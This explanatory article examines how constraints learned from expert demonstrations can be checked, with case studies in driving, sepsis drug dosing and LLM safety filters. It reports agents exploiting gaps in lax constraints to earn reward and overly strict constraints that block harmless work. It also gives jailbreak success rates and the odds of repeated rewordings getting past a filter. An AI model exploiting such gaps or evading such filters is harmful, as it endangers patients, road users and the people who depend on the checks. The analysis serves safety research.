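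The benchmark's method did best on the circle task, where the only rule is to stay within boundaries. Its cost was 98 per cent lower than SAC's, and its reward was slightly higher than that of the human demonstrators. It also cut the cost by 88 per cent on the button task and 77 per cent on the box task, but its rewards on both were far below zero. An agent that fails so badly may have a low cost because it rarely gets near the hazards, not because it has learned to avoid them.

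## What would an adequate check require?

Benchmark scores compare methods, but an engineer who has to approve a particular constraint needs to know how often the agent will break the rule and where the constraint is wrong. Enough test runs can give an upper limit on how often the agent will break the rule. To find where the constraint is wrong, the engineer can test it in well-chosen situations or try to prove that the network has some property for every possible input.

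### Counting clean runs

Suppose an agent breaks the rule in a share $p$ of its runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

At 95 per cent confidence, 3,000 runs without a violation support a violation rate below 0.1 per cent, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a clean record. A single violation among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

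Lower limits require much more testing time. At 100 seconds per run, 3,000 runs take about 83 hours, but a limit of one in a million needs 3 million runs, or nine and a half years. A simulator can shorten this time, but the limit then applies to the simulator.

The steps within a run depend on one another, so only whole runs count as independent samples. If an agent never breaks the rule in three runs of 1,000 steps each, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it breaks the rule in fewer than 63 per cent of runs.

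Retesting after every failure also makes an eventual pass weaker evidence. Suppose engineers find a violation, retrain the agent and repeat the test until a version completes 3,000 runs without a violation. Even if every version has a true violation rate of 0.1 per cent, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing. After fourteen attempts, at least one version is more likely than not to have passed.

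The limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 runs took place in fog, the limit for fog is about 10 per cent, and if none did, the test gives no limit for fog.

The check also depends on reviewers recognising violations. If they notice only half of them, 3,000 runs without a reported violation support an upper limit of 0.2 per cent on the violation rate, instead of 0.1. If they count only collisions, the limit doesn't cover other violations. A program that counts collisions would miss tailgating, for example, which Yang and Sibai give as an example of a failure that is hard to specify formally.

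Checking a soft constraint, which limits average cost, takes more runs. If a single run's cost can reach 100 units, then by a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) the true average could still be 2.2 units above the measured one after 3,000 runs, which is a lot if the budget is 5.

An engineer can apply the same formula to the constraint itself, rather than to the agent's behaviour, by drawing situations at random, asking a person whether each should be allowed, and checking whether the constraint gives the same result. If the two agree in all 300 of 300 situations, the constraint is probably wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of situations drawn this way. But an agent trained to earn reward doesn't choose its situations at random. If the constraint wrongly allows a shortcut to higher reward, even in a rare situation, training will tend to lead the agent there. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues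 (2023), in *STARC*, raise this objection to testing learned rewards on a fixed set of examples, because optimising the reward changes which situations the agent meets.

### A driver's test

Well-chosen questions can reveal more than random ones. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest set of questions that would show whether a robot shares a person's values, and compare the set to a driving test. They count a robot as aligned if its behaviour is optimal under the person's reward function.

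Their method for exact tests assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, and that the robot is rational, meaning that it acts so as to maximise its own reward. Let $w$ be the robot's weights, and let $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ be the discounted totals of each feature along two trajectories. If the robot prefers A to B, then

$$w\cdot(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)>0$$

Each answer therefore places the weights on one side of a flat boundary. Enough answers confine the weights to a region where whatever is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the person.

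One of their examples is a grid world with a green goal, white ground and blue water. The person's reward is 50 for green, −1 for white and −50 for blue. Two questions are enough to check a robot here: would it rather go to the goal than visit more white cells, and would it rather cross white cells than blue ones? Any rational robot for which both answers are yes behaves optimally in this world, whatever its exact reward weights.

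How much a check must test depends on what engineers can assume about the constraint. Suppose they know that it has the form "keep at least $d$ metres away". They can then confirm that $d$ is between 18 and 22 by checking that the constraint forbids 18 metres and permits 22. The same two tests would verify a neural network only at those two distances, because it need not have a single boundary and could still forbid 30 metres.

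Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be complicated and can even come from a neural network whose last step is a weighted sum. That would fit many constraint networks, but the person's preferences would need to use the same features, or at least be close to a weighted sum of them. In the Ant's constraint network, those features are the 40 units in the last hidden layer, and nobody has names for them.

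A tester can verify less by asking about a robot's actions than by asking about its preferences. The tester can ask what the robot would do in a given state, but a robot that chooses partly at random may do something else the next time. Brown and colleagues therefore conclude that exact verification is impossible from such questions alone, and propose rules of thumb for choosing which states to ask about.

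An engineer can easily compute the cost that a learned constraint assigns to any state and action. Checking those costs is harder, because the engineer needs the correct answers and nobody has written the rule down. Brown and colleagues address this case too. In a simulated driving task, they collected preferences between pairs of trajectories and turned them into a test. When a simulated person answered consistently, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of these tests had only six questions, selected from 100 preferences. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was right 72 per cent of the time.

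The same approach could work for constraints if people judged whether individual runs were acceptable. A driver may be able to see that a gap is too small without knowing a formula. But 72 per cent is far too low to approve a safety rule. With a neural network, the test would also give no guarantee about situations the questions didn't cover. Testers would have to run the agent as well, because Brown and colleagues assume that the robot acts on the values it reports, and an agent may not obey its constraint.

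### Constraints with a stated confidence

A learning algorithm could also report a confidence level for the constraint it learns, so that people know when to trust that constraint. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the user chooses a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and the algorithm is designed to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

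For each trajectory, a network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution. Liu and colleagues' benchmark method does something similar for single state-action pairs, but it uses the mean as the permission score. Subramanian and colleagues use a value near the bottom of the distribution. At 90 per cent confidence, it is the value that the true score exceeds with a probability of 90 per cent. Two examples with the same mean show the effect:

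| Parameters | Mean | Score used at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| (40, 10) | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The parameters behave roughly like counts of evidence for and against permitting the trajectory. With little evidence, the distribution is wide and the score is low, so the constraint is strict. As evidence accumulates, the score rises towards the mean and the constraint relaxes.

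This also signals when there are too few demonstrations. The user sets a target reward as well as a confidence level. If an agent trained under the constraint cannot reach the target, the user collects more demonstrations and repeats the process. In a simulated walking task at 80 per cent confidence, agents earned more reward with 300 demonstrations than with 100, and ended up breaking the rule in fewer than 20 per cent of runs with both. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 150, raising the confidence from 30 to 90 per cent reduced both the violations and the reward.

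The signal can be misleading. Reward may stay low because the true rule is costly to obey or because training went badly. More demonstrations also don't help if they repeat what is already known. In the example with cells A, B and C, a cautious learner would go on forbidding all three. (Sample bounds such as those of Yue and colleagues don't solve this either, since they concern the whole set of constraints that fit.)

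The guarantee also covers only one kind of error, which is a constraint that is too lenient. A constraint that forbids everything meets any confidence level, because it is at least as strict as the true one. The derivation also sets the score for one trajectory at a time. If each of 20 trajectories independently had a 90 per cent chance of getting a strict enough score, the chance that all 20 did would be only 12 per cent.

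The experiments test the guarantee only indirectly. On five robot tasks at 70 per cent confidence, the violation rate fell below 30 per cent on all but a pole-balancing task that is hard for every method. Subramanian and colleagues take this as support for the guarantee, but the rate could be this low even if every learned constraint were too lax. If all 50 of their training runs produced a constraint slightly laxer than the true one, and each agent broke the true rule a quarter of the time, the violation rate would still be only 25 per cent.

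They also checked the probabilities directly, using 500 simulated trajectories, half of them allowed. The method's estimates matched the correct labels better than those of the benchmark's method on four of the five tasks. This check is useful but requires labels, which they had because the rule was known. They acknowledge that their method assumes experts make no mistakes and cannot guarantee that an agent will never break the true constraint.

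### Distance from the true constraint

When testers do know the true constraint, they could measure errors better than with the squared error, which penalises many differences that don't affect behaviour. Researchers who study learned rewards have developed two such measures. EPIC, from Gleave and colleagues' 2020 paper, first removes "shaping", which means bonuses that an agent gets for entering a state and loses again on leaving it. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen distribution of states and actions, and converts it into a distance:

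$$\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

The result is 0 when the two rewards differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

STARC, from Skalse and colleagues, also accounts for how the environment moves from state to state. It removes every difference that doesn't affect how policies rank, divides each reward by its size, and measures the distance between the two results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, and that EPIC gives no such limit. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC measure and 0.78 for EPIC.

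Part of this carries over to constraints if costs are treated as negative rewards. Suppose every trajectory that passes through one of two cells also passes through the other. If the learned function puts the cost on the first cell when it belongs on the second, squared error counts both cells as wrong. STARC would correctly treat the two cost functions as identical, provided the costs are adjusted for discounting.

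The guarantee is useful too. Write $c^*$ for the true cost function, $c$ for the learned one and $d$ for the distance between them. If the learned cost of a policy $\pi$ is no higher than that of the expert $\pi_E$, then

$$J^{\pi}(c^*)-J^{\pi_E}(c^*)\le U\,\Delta\,d$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest true cost of any policy, and $U$ is a constant that does not depend on the two cost functions. A small distance therefore limits how far such an agent can exceed the expert's true cost.

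But a constraint has a budget, which STARC doesn't take into account. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding a cost of 1 to every step raises the total cost of every policy by 10. The ranking of policies doesn't change, so the distance is zero, yet with a budget of 5 the new constraint forbids every policy. Doubling all the costs also leaves the distance at zero, although a policy whose cost rises from 4 to 8 is now over budget. A measure for constraints could subtract the budget from the cost first, so that every limit becomes zero and doubling doesn't change which policies are allowed. It would then have to keep the constant part that STARC removes.

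Hard constraints are a worse fit for STARC distances. With a budget of zero, raising one state's cost from 0 to 0.001 forbids that state but barely changes the distance. Two cost functions can also forbid exactly the same policies but rank those policies differently, and the STARC distance between them would then be above zero.

A simpler measure is the largest gap between two cost functions at any state and action. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) uses it as one part of a distance between whole tasks. If no cost is off by more than 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, no policy's total discounted cost can be off by more than 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. This limit is easy to understand and can be compared with a cost budget, but an error in a single cell that no agent visits makes the measure as large as the same error in every cell would.

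Estimates are also rough in continuous spaces. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward for a simulated robot arm with a version that differed only in shaping. The true distance was 0, but they estimated it as 0.90. Their estimate for the exact opposite reward was 1.71. Such estimates can help rank candidates, but they can't support a rule like "approve anything below 0.1". All these measures also require the true constraint, so they can improve benchmarks but can't check a constraint learned from real drivers.

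### How a proof can cover every input

Tests and questions examine single points, and a network can behave differently between them. A network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region. Consider a tiny constraint network whose only input is the gap $g$ to the car in front, in metres:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2-g),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,1-g),\qquad c=h_1-h_2$$

Suppose a cost of 0.5 or more counts as forbidden, and engineers want to prove that the network forbids every gap from 0 to 1 metre. The simplest method computes a range for each unit. For these gaps, $h_1$ lies between 1 and 2, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1, so the cost is at least 1 − 1 = 0. Because this bound is below 0.5, it neither proves nor disproves that the network forbids all these gaps.

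The verifier then cuts the region in half and tries again:

| Gap | Lowest $h_1$ | Highest $h_2$ | Cost is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both halves pass, so the statement is proved for all the infinitely many gaps between 0 and 1 metre.

The first attempt failed because it combined the value of $h_1$ at a gap of 1 metre with the value of $h_2$ at a gap of 0, and no car can be at both distances at once. Linear bound propagation avoids this by tracking how each unit depends on the input. Here $h_1$ is $2-g$ and $h_2$ is $1-g$, so $g$ cancels and the cost is exactly 1 over the whole region, without cutting it up. If a unit switches on or off inside the region, no single line describes it, so the verifier bounds it between two lines. This loses some precision, so the region still has to be cut many times for larger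 networks.

A verifier can produce a proof, produce a counterexample, or run out of time without an answer. Running out of time is not evidence that the statement being checked is false.

### Barrier functions learned from experts

Engineers already use such proofs on a close relative of the constraint function. A control barrier function $B$ gives each state a number, and a controller tries to keep that number from falling below zero. For the car that brakes in front of a tree, one such function is

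$$B=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

$B$ is the distance to the tree minus the stopping distance. At 20 metres per second with a braking power of 8, $B$ is 5 when the car is 30 metres away and −10 when it is 15 metres away. Under full braking, the distance to the tree and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so $B$ stays constant. A car that starts with $B\ge 0$ can therefore always keep $B\ge 0$.

In general, a valid barrier function has to meet two conditions. No failure state may have $B\ge 0$, and in every state where $B\ge 0$, some available control must keep $B$ from falling below zero.

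Yang and Sibai use the labels from their learned constraint to train a neural network as a barrier function. Training penalises the network if a state labelled safe gets a negative value, if one labelled unsafe gets a positive value, or if the value falls too fast in safe states. These penalties encourage the two conditions at the sampled states but don't prove that they hold elsewhere. Yang and Sibai note that neural barrier functions scale up more easily than those from older methods but lose the guarantee of correctness.

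They check the results by running the controllers and counting collisions, which was enough to reveal the quadrotor's high failure rate. The robot that can stop instantly had no collisions, but that only supports a limit on its collision rate, like the one computed above.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, show what a proof would involve. They divide the state space into small triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and compute bounds on the network, its slope and the system's motion in each one. If the bounds don't settle whether the barrier conditions hold in a piece, they split it across its longest edge and repeat.

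On a home computer with a modest graphics card, their program proved the conditions for all six networks they tested. One with two layers of 64 units took under 2 seconds, compared with more than 10 minutes for an older type of solver. The largest, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took about two and a half minutes. But another network with two layers of 64 units took 36 minutes and required about 3 million pieces, so the number of units is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for another common type of network, so its algorithm can show either that a function is valid or that it is invalid.

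### How large a network can be

The annual competition for network verifiers gives an idea of the problems that researchers now attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the tasks, which include these:

| Task | Inputs that vary | Parameters | What the tool must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | A condition holds throughout the state space |
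| Collision advice for aircraft | 5 | 13,000 | The advice is right in given ranges of inputs |
| Classifying small images | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image don't change its label |
| Classifying large photographs | up to about 150,000 | 138 million | The same |

These are the sizes of the problems the organisers set, and the tools may not solve all of them within the time limit.

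The networks in the last row are more than 30,000 times as large as the control certificates, but the statements about them are much narrower. Each covers only tiny changes to one photograph, and in the easiest cases only a single pixel changes. A safety certificate has to hold everywhere, and a reviewer would want the same of a constraint.

The Ant's constraint network is small by these standards, with 6,561 parameters, but it has 121 inputs. Halving every input range once would produce about $2.7\times10^{36}$ pieces. Good verifiers don't split every input, and they may be able to check a statement in which most inputs vary only slightly. Checking a statement about all the robot's possible postures and speeds would be much harder than the control tasks in the competition. The motorway constraint of Gaurav and colleagues has two inputs and should be easy to check.

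Verifiers can also make mistakes. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and some of its tasks exist only to catch faulty tools. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds them, which can change the result very close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026 for this reason, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software.

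### A proof needs a written rule

The size of the network is a technical obstacle that will probably shrink. A more basic problem is that a verifier can only prove a statement that someone has written down. Vertovec and colleagues give their program the set of safe states in advance. For a cart that balances a pole, this set contains the states in which the cart's position is between −2 and 2. People use ICRL when they cannot write down such a set.

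If an engineer gave the verifier the learned constraint instead of the true safe set, the proof would show only that the barrier function agrees with that constraint, including its mistakes.

The best reply is that people can often write part of a rule even when they can't write all of it. Subramanian and colleagues describe real-world constraints as "too numerous and complex to be specified completely", which leaves room for specifying some of them. For a driving constraint, engineers could write and check statements such as these:

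- The constraint never marks a collision state as safe.
- If everything else stays the same, a smaller gap never turns a forbidden situation into a permitted one.
- A car that is standing still in a traffic jam is permitted.

Checks like these would have caught errors in Baert and colleagues' formulas. Their motorway formula forbids driving below 74 kilometres per hour, so it fails the statement about the traffic jam. In their PointGoal formula, the limit for one hazard rises when another hazard comes closer, which would probably violate a statement like the second. Network verifiers can also handle such comparisons. The 2026 competition includes tasks that check that a larger input never leads to a smaller output, and its new file format was developed partly to express statements that apply one network to several inputs.

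If a verifier proved that the constraint forbids every collision state, an agent that fully obeyed the constraint would never collide. By the lemma of Qadri and colleagues, it would also stay out of the states that inevitably lead to a collision. The agent's obedience would need a separate proof or separate test runs.

But engineers who can describe every collision state could give that description to the agent directly, without learning from experts. They could also use it alongside the network and forbid any state that either one forbids, which would rule out every collision state without a verifier. A proof about the network is then mainly evidence of how well it learned. If the network marks some collisions as safe, there is little reason to trust it on subtler matters, such as how large a gap to leave in heavy rain.

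Wrong constraints can also easily satisfy partial statements. A constraint that forbids everything passes the first two statements in the list, and one that forbids everything except standing in a traffic jam passes all three, as long as a car in a traffic jam isn't touching another. Each extra statement rules out more wrong constraints, but people have to think of it and write it correctly. In the capture-the-flag studies, people often approved formulas that allowed a loss.

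How easily engineers can specify a violation also depends on the network's inputs. If the gap is an input, they can simply write "the gap is zero". If the input is a camera image, they would have to describe every image that shows a collision. In the off-road example, they can write that the vehicle must not lie on its side, provided its tilt is an input, but they can't write which terrain would tip it over, which is what they wanted to learn from skilled drivers. A verifier has no specification to check that part against, so the evidence has to come from test runs and from people who judge individual cases.

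## What can go wrong when an unchecked constraint controls an agent?

If nobody tests a learned constraint, its mistakes can carry over into the agent's behaviour. Researchers have seen agents break planted rules and seen constraints forbid harmless behaviour, but only in simulators, on recorded data and in tests of language models. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published case in which an agent using a constraint learned by ICRL injured anyone, so physical harm remains hypothetical.

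### One wrong answer in a thousand

Suppose a delivery robot can choose among 1,000 plans, 600 safe and 400 dangerous. The best safe plan earns a reward of 80. A learned constraint classifies 999 of the plans correctly, an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, but permits one dangerous plan, a shortcut across a busy road that earns 95. An agent that picked a permitted plan at random would take the shortcut once in 601 tries on average, but one trained to maximise reward would take it every time, because no other permitted plan earns as much.

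An engineer who checked 300 plans at random would have a 70 per cent chance of missing the error. The same error would do no harm if the shortcut earned only 60, since the agent would prefer the safe plan worth 80. The constraint's accuracy is 99.9 per cent in both cases. The harmful case is to be expected, because people mainly need constraints where dangerous behaviour earns more reward than safe behaviour.

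The same error rate also becomes more dangerous as the number of tempting plans grows. Suppose the constraint wrongly permits each dangerous plan with a probability of 0.1 per cent, independently of the others. An agent that finds the best permitted plan will choose a dangerous one if the constraint permits at least one that earns more than the best safe plan:

| Dangerous plans that earn more than the best safe plan | Chance that the agent chooses one |
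|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

In practice, a network's errors are correlated, because it gives similar plans similar scores, and training often misses the best plan. Each round of ICRL training also provides a partial defence by tending to close the gaps that the latest agent found. But gaps that no agent reached stay open, and a later agent may find one if engineers change its reward, start it somewhere else or train it for longer.

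It is unclear how often this happens. The violation rates in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, for example, don't separate violations due to gaps in the constraint from those due to poor training.

### Who pays for each kind of error

When a constraint is too lax, the people harmed are often those who had no say in using it, such as pedestrians, other drivers or patients. When it is too strict, it is usually the operator who loses time or reward. A single wrongly forbidden plan rarely matters much. If the robot cannot take the plan worth 80, it takes the next best, which may be worth 79. The loss becomes large when the constraint forbids whole regions that the experts merely had no reason to visit, an error researchers have often observed.

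Developers can see the reward lost to an overly strict constraint during training, but they may not notice that a constraint is too lax until there is an accident. If they adjust a constraint mainly to recover lost reward, they will therefore tend to loosen it.

Strict rules can be dangerous too, as with the simulated cars that left the road to keep a long gap. In medicine, a rule against high doses protects one patient from an overdose but may keep another from getting a drug that would have saved them.

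### Habits that turn into rules

A constraint can also match the expert's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose the doctors in a hospital routinely give older patients too little of a drug. An algorithm that treats these doctors as optimal will infer that larger doses are forbidden for older patients. This is the true constraint behind the doctors' behaviour, but not the intended one. An agent trained on it will keep giving older patients too little, however much reward a better dose would bring.

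The benchmark's motorway recordings raise a similar problem, because many of the cars were driving faster than 126 kilometres per hour on German roads without a speed limit. A constraint that exactly reproduced these drivers' limits would permit speeds that many countries forbid.

Liu and colleagues tested several methods on demonstrations that violated the constraint they had built in. The maximum entropy method performed best, but the violations were random errors rather than habits the demonstrators shared.

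### Constraints learned from real drivers

Gaurav and colleagues applied three methods to the same motorway recordings, and the methods learned different rules for high speeds. Near 40 metres per second, the rule from their own method required a distance of 125 to 150 metres to the vehicle in front, and the rules from the other two required 160 to 180 metres. A car travelling 155 metres behind another at that speed would obey the first rule and break the other two.

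Without the true rule, nobody can tell which method is right. Gaurav and colleagues' own method gives a high cost to fewer of the drivers' recorded situations. This is reasonable evidence that its constraint is not too strict, but a constraint that is too lax would produce the same result.

*DRIVE* is a planning system for self-driving cars that learns soft constraints from the way expert drivers move from one state to the next. *DRIVE* (2025) models the probability of each move as

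$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)\ \propto\ e^{-\phi(s_t,\,s_{t+1})}$$

where $\phi$ is the cost of the move. Training raises the probability of the experts' moves, so unusual moves end up with high costs. However, an unusual move can be the right one. Drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, for example, so an emergency stop could look like a violation.

The cost function in *DRIVE* is also convex, so the cost of a move halfway between two others can't exceed the higher of their two costs. If experts pass a stopped car on the left about as often as on the right, both moves have a low cost, and so does the move halfway between them, which leads straight into the stopped car. A planner that used this cost function would need a separate rule against collisions.

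Subramanian and colleagues tested their confidence-based method on the benchmark's two motorway tasks, whose rules are known. At 70 per cent confidence, the method led to fewer violations and more reward than the other methods. But the other cars in these tasks follow recorded paths, so the tests don't show what would happen if human drivers reacted to the agent. Counting accidents in simulation can also miss errors, such as the debatable lane rule in Baert and colleagues' formula.

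### Drug doses in intensive care

Researchers have also learned constraints from records of human decisions in medicine. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) uses intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the agent recommends an amount of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. It receives 48 measurements per patient, including heart rate and blood test results. The reward depends on a standard score for organ failure.

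An agent cannot test dangerous doses on patients, so Fang and colleagues trained a model to imitate the records and predict how patients respond. They then used this model to generate treatments with a very high reward, and labelled those treatments as violations. Training gives these treatments a high cost and the doctors' treatments a low one. The cost also depends on the patient's history, because doctors base their treatment on what happened earlier as well as on current measurements.

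The labelling step assumes that any treatment that looks much better than the doctors' must break a rule, so the algorithm would learn to forbid a better treatment even if it were safe. Fang and colleagues assume that the doctors' decisions are optimal and acknowledge that this may not hold. They also interpret higher mortality as a sign that the same doctors decided poorly, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

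Vasopressor doses are typically between 0.1 and 0.2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and doses above 0.75 are associated with higher mortality. The next table shows how often doctors and agents exceeded 0.75, and how often the dose changed by more than 0.75 between two steps:

| Who chose the dose | Dose above 0.75 | Change above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2.27% | 2.45% |
| Agent without a constraint | 7.44% | 21.00% |
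| Agent with a hand-written limit | 0% | 0% |
| Agent with the learned constraint | 0% | 0% |

The second row is direct evidence that an agent trained only for reward can recommend dangerous treatment. The agent with the hand-written limit avoided high doses by recommending almost no vasopressor. The highest dose recommended by the agent with the learned constraint was 0.11. Fang and colleagues consider this appropriate, but it is close to the bottom of the typical range. Doctors sometimes gave more than six times as much, and some of those patients may have needed it. The learned constraint may therefore be dangerously strict for the sickest patients, though nobody has tested this.

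Fang and colleagues also found that the learned cost rises with mortality and is higher when measurements such as blood pressure are outside the normal range. These findings show that the cost reflects how ill a patient is, but not that the constraint identifies bad treatment, because very ill patients die more often even when their doctors do everything right.

To evaluate the agents, they ranked equal numbers of patients who had survived and died by how closely the agent's dose matched the doctor's, then computed the share of survivors in the closer half. This share would be about 50 per cent by chance. For fluid and vasopressor together, it was 60.0 per cent with the learned constraint and 58.9 per cent for the same algorithm without any constraint. Both figures varied by about 1.4 points between runs, so the constraint may have made no difference. An older algorithm scored 51.2 per cent,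 so most of the improvement over it came from changing the algorithm.

This score also rewards low doses. Doctors give less vasopressor to patients who are less ill, and those patients are more likely to survive. An agent that recommends almost no vasopressor will therefore agree most with doctors whose patients were likely to survive. The agent with the hand-written limit recommended almost none and scored 59.9 per cent on vasopressor alone, compared with 51.5 per cent for the older algorithm. Fang and colleagues rejected its doses as too low to help patients.

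Other results in the paper conflict. The root-mean-square difference between the agent's vasopressor doses and the doctors' was 1.13, while a policy of giving none differed from the doctors' doses by only 0.32. If both figures describe the same patients in the same units, an agent whose doses never exceed 0.11 could differ from the doctors by at most 0.43, well below the reported 1.13. Two standard ways of estimating a policy's value from past records also disagreed, with one ranking the agent first among ten policies and the other ranking it last.

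Fang and colleagues obtained similarly mixed results for ventilator settings. Both studies used only past records, so no patient received the recommended treatment. They state that there may be other safety issues they have not checked.

### Safety constraints for language models

The ICRL survey by Liu and colleagues proposes inferring safety constraints from data for language models too. Chen, As and Krause (2025) do something close to this in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, which treats writing as a decision problem where the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Unlike in ICRL, each training text is labeled safe or unsafe, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer what is forbidden from what an expert avoided.

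Their method, called SaP, computes a list of features $f$ from the language model's internal activity. It classes a text as safe if

$$\phi_k\cdot f\le \xi_k\quad\text{for every } k$$

Training sets each list of weights $\phi_k$ and each threshold $\xi_k$. Each inequality defines one flat side, or facet, of a region that contains the safe texts. If the model's activity leaves this region while the model is writing, the method moves the activity back towards the region, with as small a change as possible, before the model produces the next token.

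Chen and colleagues tested the method on three small models from 2023 and 2024, using nine kinds of attack that try to make a model produce harmful text:

| Model | Successful attacks without SaP | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. But under many attacks, Ministral in particular produced incoherent text, which may stop an attack without giving the user a sensible answer. The training data also included examples of the three most effective attacks on each model. The test examples of those attacks came from the same collection, so these attackers had not adapted to the defence.

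One comparison suggests that accuracy on labelled examples is a poor guide to how well a constraint works in use. On Llama2, an ordinary neural classifier judged 97 per cent of test examples correctly and SaP 91 per cent, but SaP defended the model better when Chen and colleagues used each to steer it. They credit SaP's geometric form, so the difference may reflect how well each method steers the model as well as how well it resists attack.

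There is some evidence that people can interpret the facets. Chen and colleagues measured how much each facet revealed about 14 categories of harm, although training had not used the category labels. Facets responded more selectively when the model had a layer designed to separate concepts. Without it, one facet responded to eight categories. In texts about child abuse, with the layer in place, hiding words about bullying strongly affected one facet, and hiding words about sexual content strongly affected another. Such tests help a reader label a facet, but they don't show everything it forbids. Many facets hardly ever responded to violations in the training data, and the method has no formal guarantee.

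In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) simplified the constraint by training a separate one for each category and computing the features with a sparse autoencoder. On Qwen3.5-9B, two facets were enough for 12 of the 14 categories. Accuracy on the instruction-tuned version was between 95 and 99 per cent in the 13 categories with results. Fewer facets sometimes made the constraint worse. For child abuse on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy was 83 per cent with two facets and 93 per cent for an earlier version with five.

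Even two facets have 32,768 weights to interpret, because each facet assigns a weight to each of 16,384 features. Uehara and colleagues argue that each facet's direction and threshold have a clear geometric meaning, and that people could adjust them without retraining. For one variant of their method, they leave it to future work to connect the learned directions to particular features.

Another test measured over-strictness on 482 prompts with Qwen2-1.5B. The constraint raised the share of harmful prompts that were blocked from 82.4 to 84.1 per cent, but it lowered the share of helpful prompts that got through from 96.5 to 89.3 per cent. A separate safety model that checked the answers blocked 83.0 per cent of harmful prompts and let through 95.5 per cent of helpful ones, although each check took about 330 times as long.

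When harmful text is rare, most of the text that a fairly accurate constraint blocks can be harmless. On Qwen3.5-9B, a single constraint for all 14 categories wrongly flagged 6.8 per cent of safe examples and missed 5.2 per cent of unsafe ones. At these rates, if a service received 10,000 messages and 100 were unsafe, the constraint would catch about 95 of the unsafe messages but also flag about 673 safe ones, so nearly nine in ten flagged messages would be harmless.

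An attacker can also keep trying. If each new wording independently had a 5.2 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 66 per cent. This is only an illustration, because Uehara and colleagues did not test attacks. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

### Are the alternatives any better?

The unconstrained sepsis agent chose dangerous doses, which suggests that a learned constraint with errors may still be better than none. It is less clear whether such a constraint is better than rules written by people or agents that imitate experts.

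Written rules are incomplete, but a reader can see what they cover. Fang and colleagues wrote a rule for sepsis that penalised giving more than 2,000 millilitres of fluid in four hours or a vasopressor dose above 1. They point out that such a rule ignores differences between patients and treats a small excess the same as a large one. These are good reasons to want a learned constraint, but they don't explain why the agent almost stopped giving vasopressors. The highest dose it recommended was 0.0011, and the rule allowed about 900 times as much. Something in the training probably caused this, so the result is weak evidence against written rules.

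They also asked GPT-4 to write a cost function, which added a penalty for sudden increases in dose. The learned constraint had the best combined agreement score with three of the four training algorithms, though one of those leads was only a quarter of a point. GPT-4's function scored best with the fourth. The score favours low doses, so it is weak evidence for either.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains an agent to copy the expert's action in each state. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that small mistakes can build up, because each one may take the agent further from anything the expert demonstrated. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of leaving familiar situations at each step, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 100 steps. Cloned behaviour is also hard to transfer to environments that work differently.

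On the other hand, an agent that only imitates has no incentive to look for gaps in a rule. Gaurav and colleagues say they have no definitive evidence that learning a constraint leads to better or worse behaviour than imitation. A clearer advantage of ICRL is that it produces a separate function, which engineers can test, correct and combine with written rules. If nobody does, much of that advantage is lost, but the agent is still trained to find the most rewarding behaviour the function permits.
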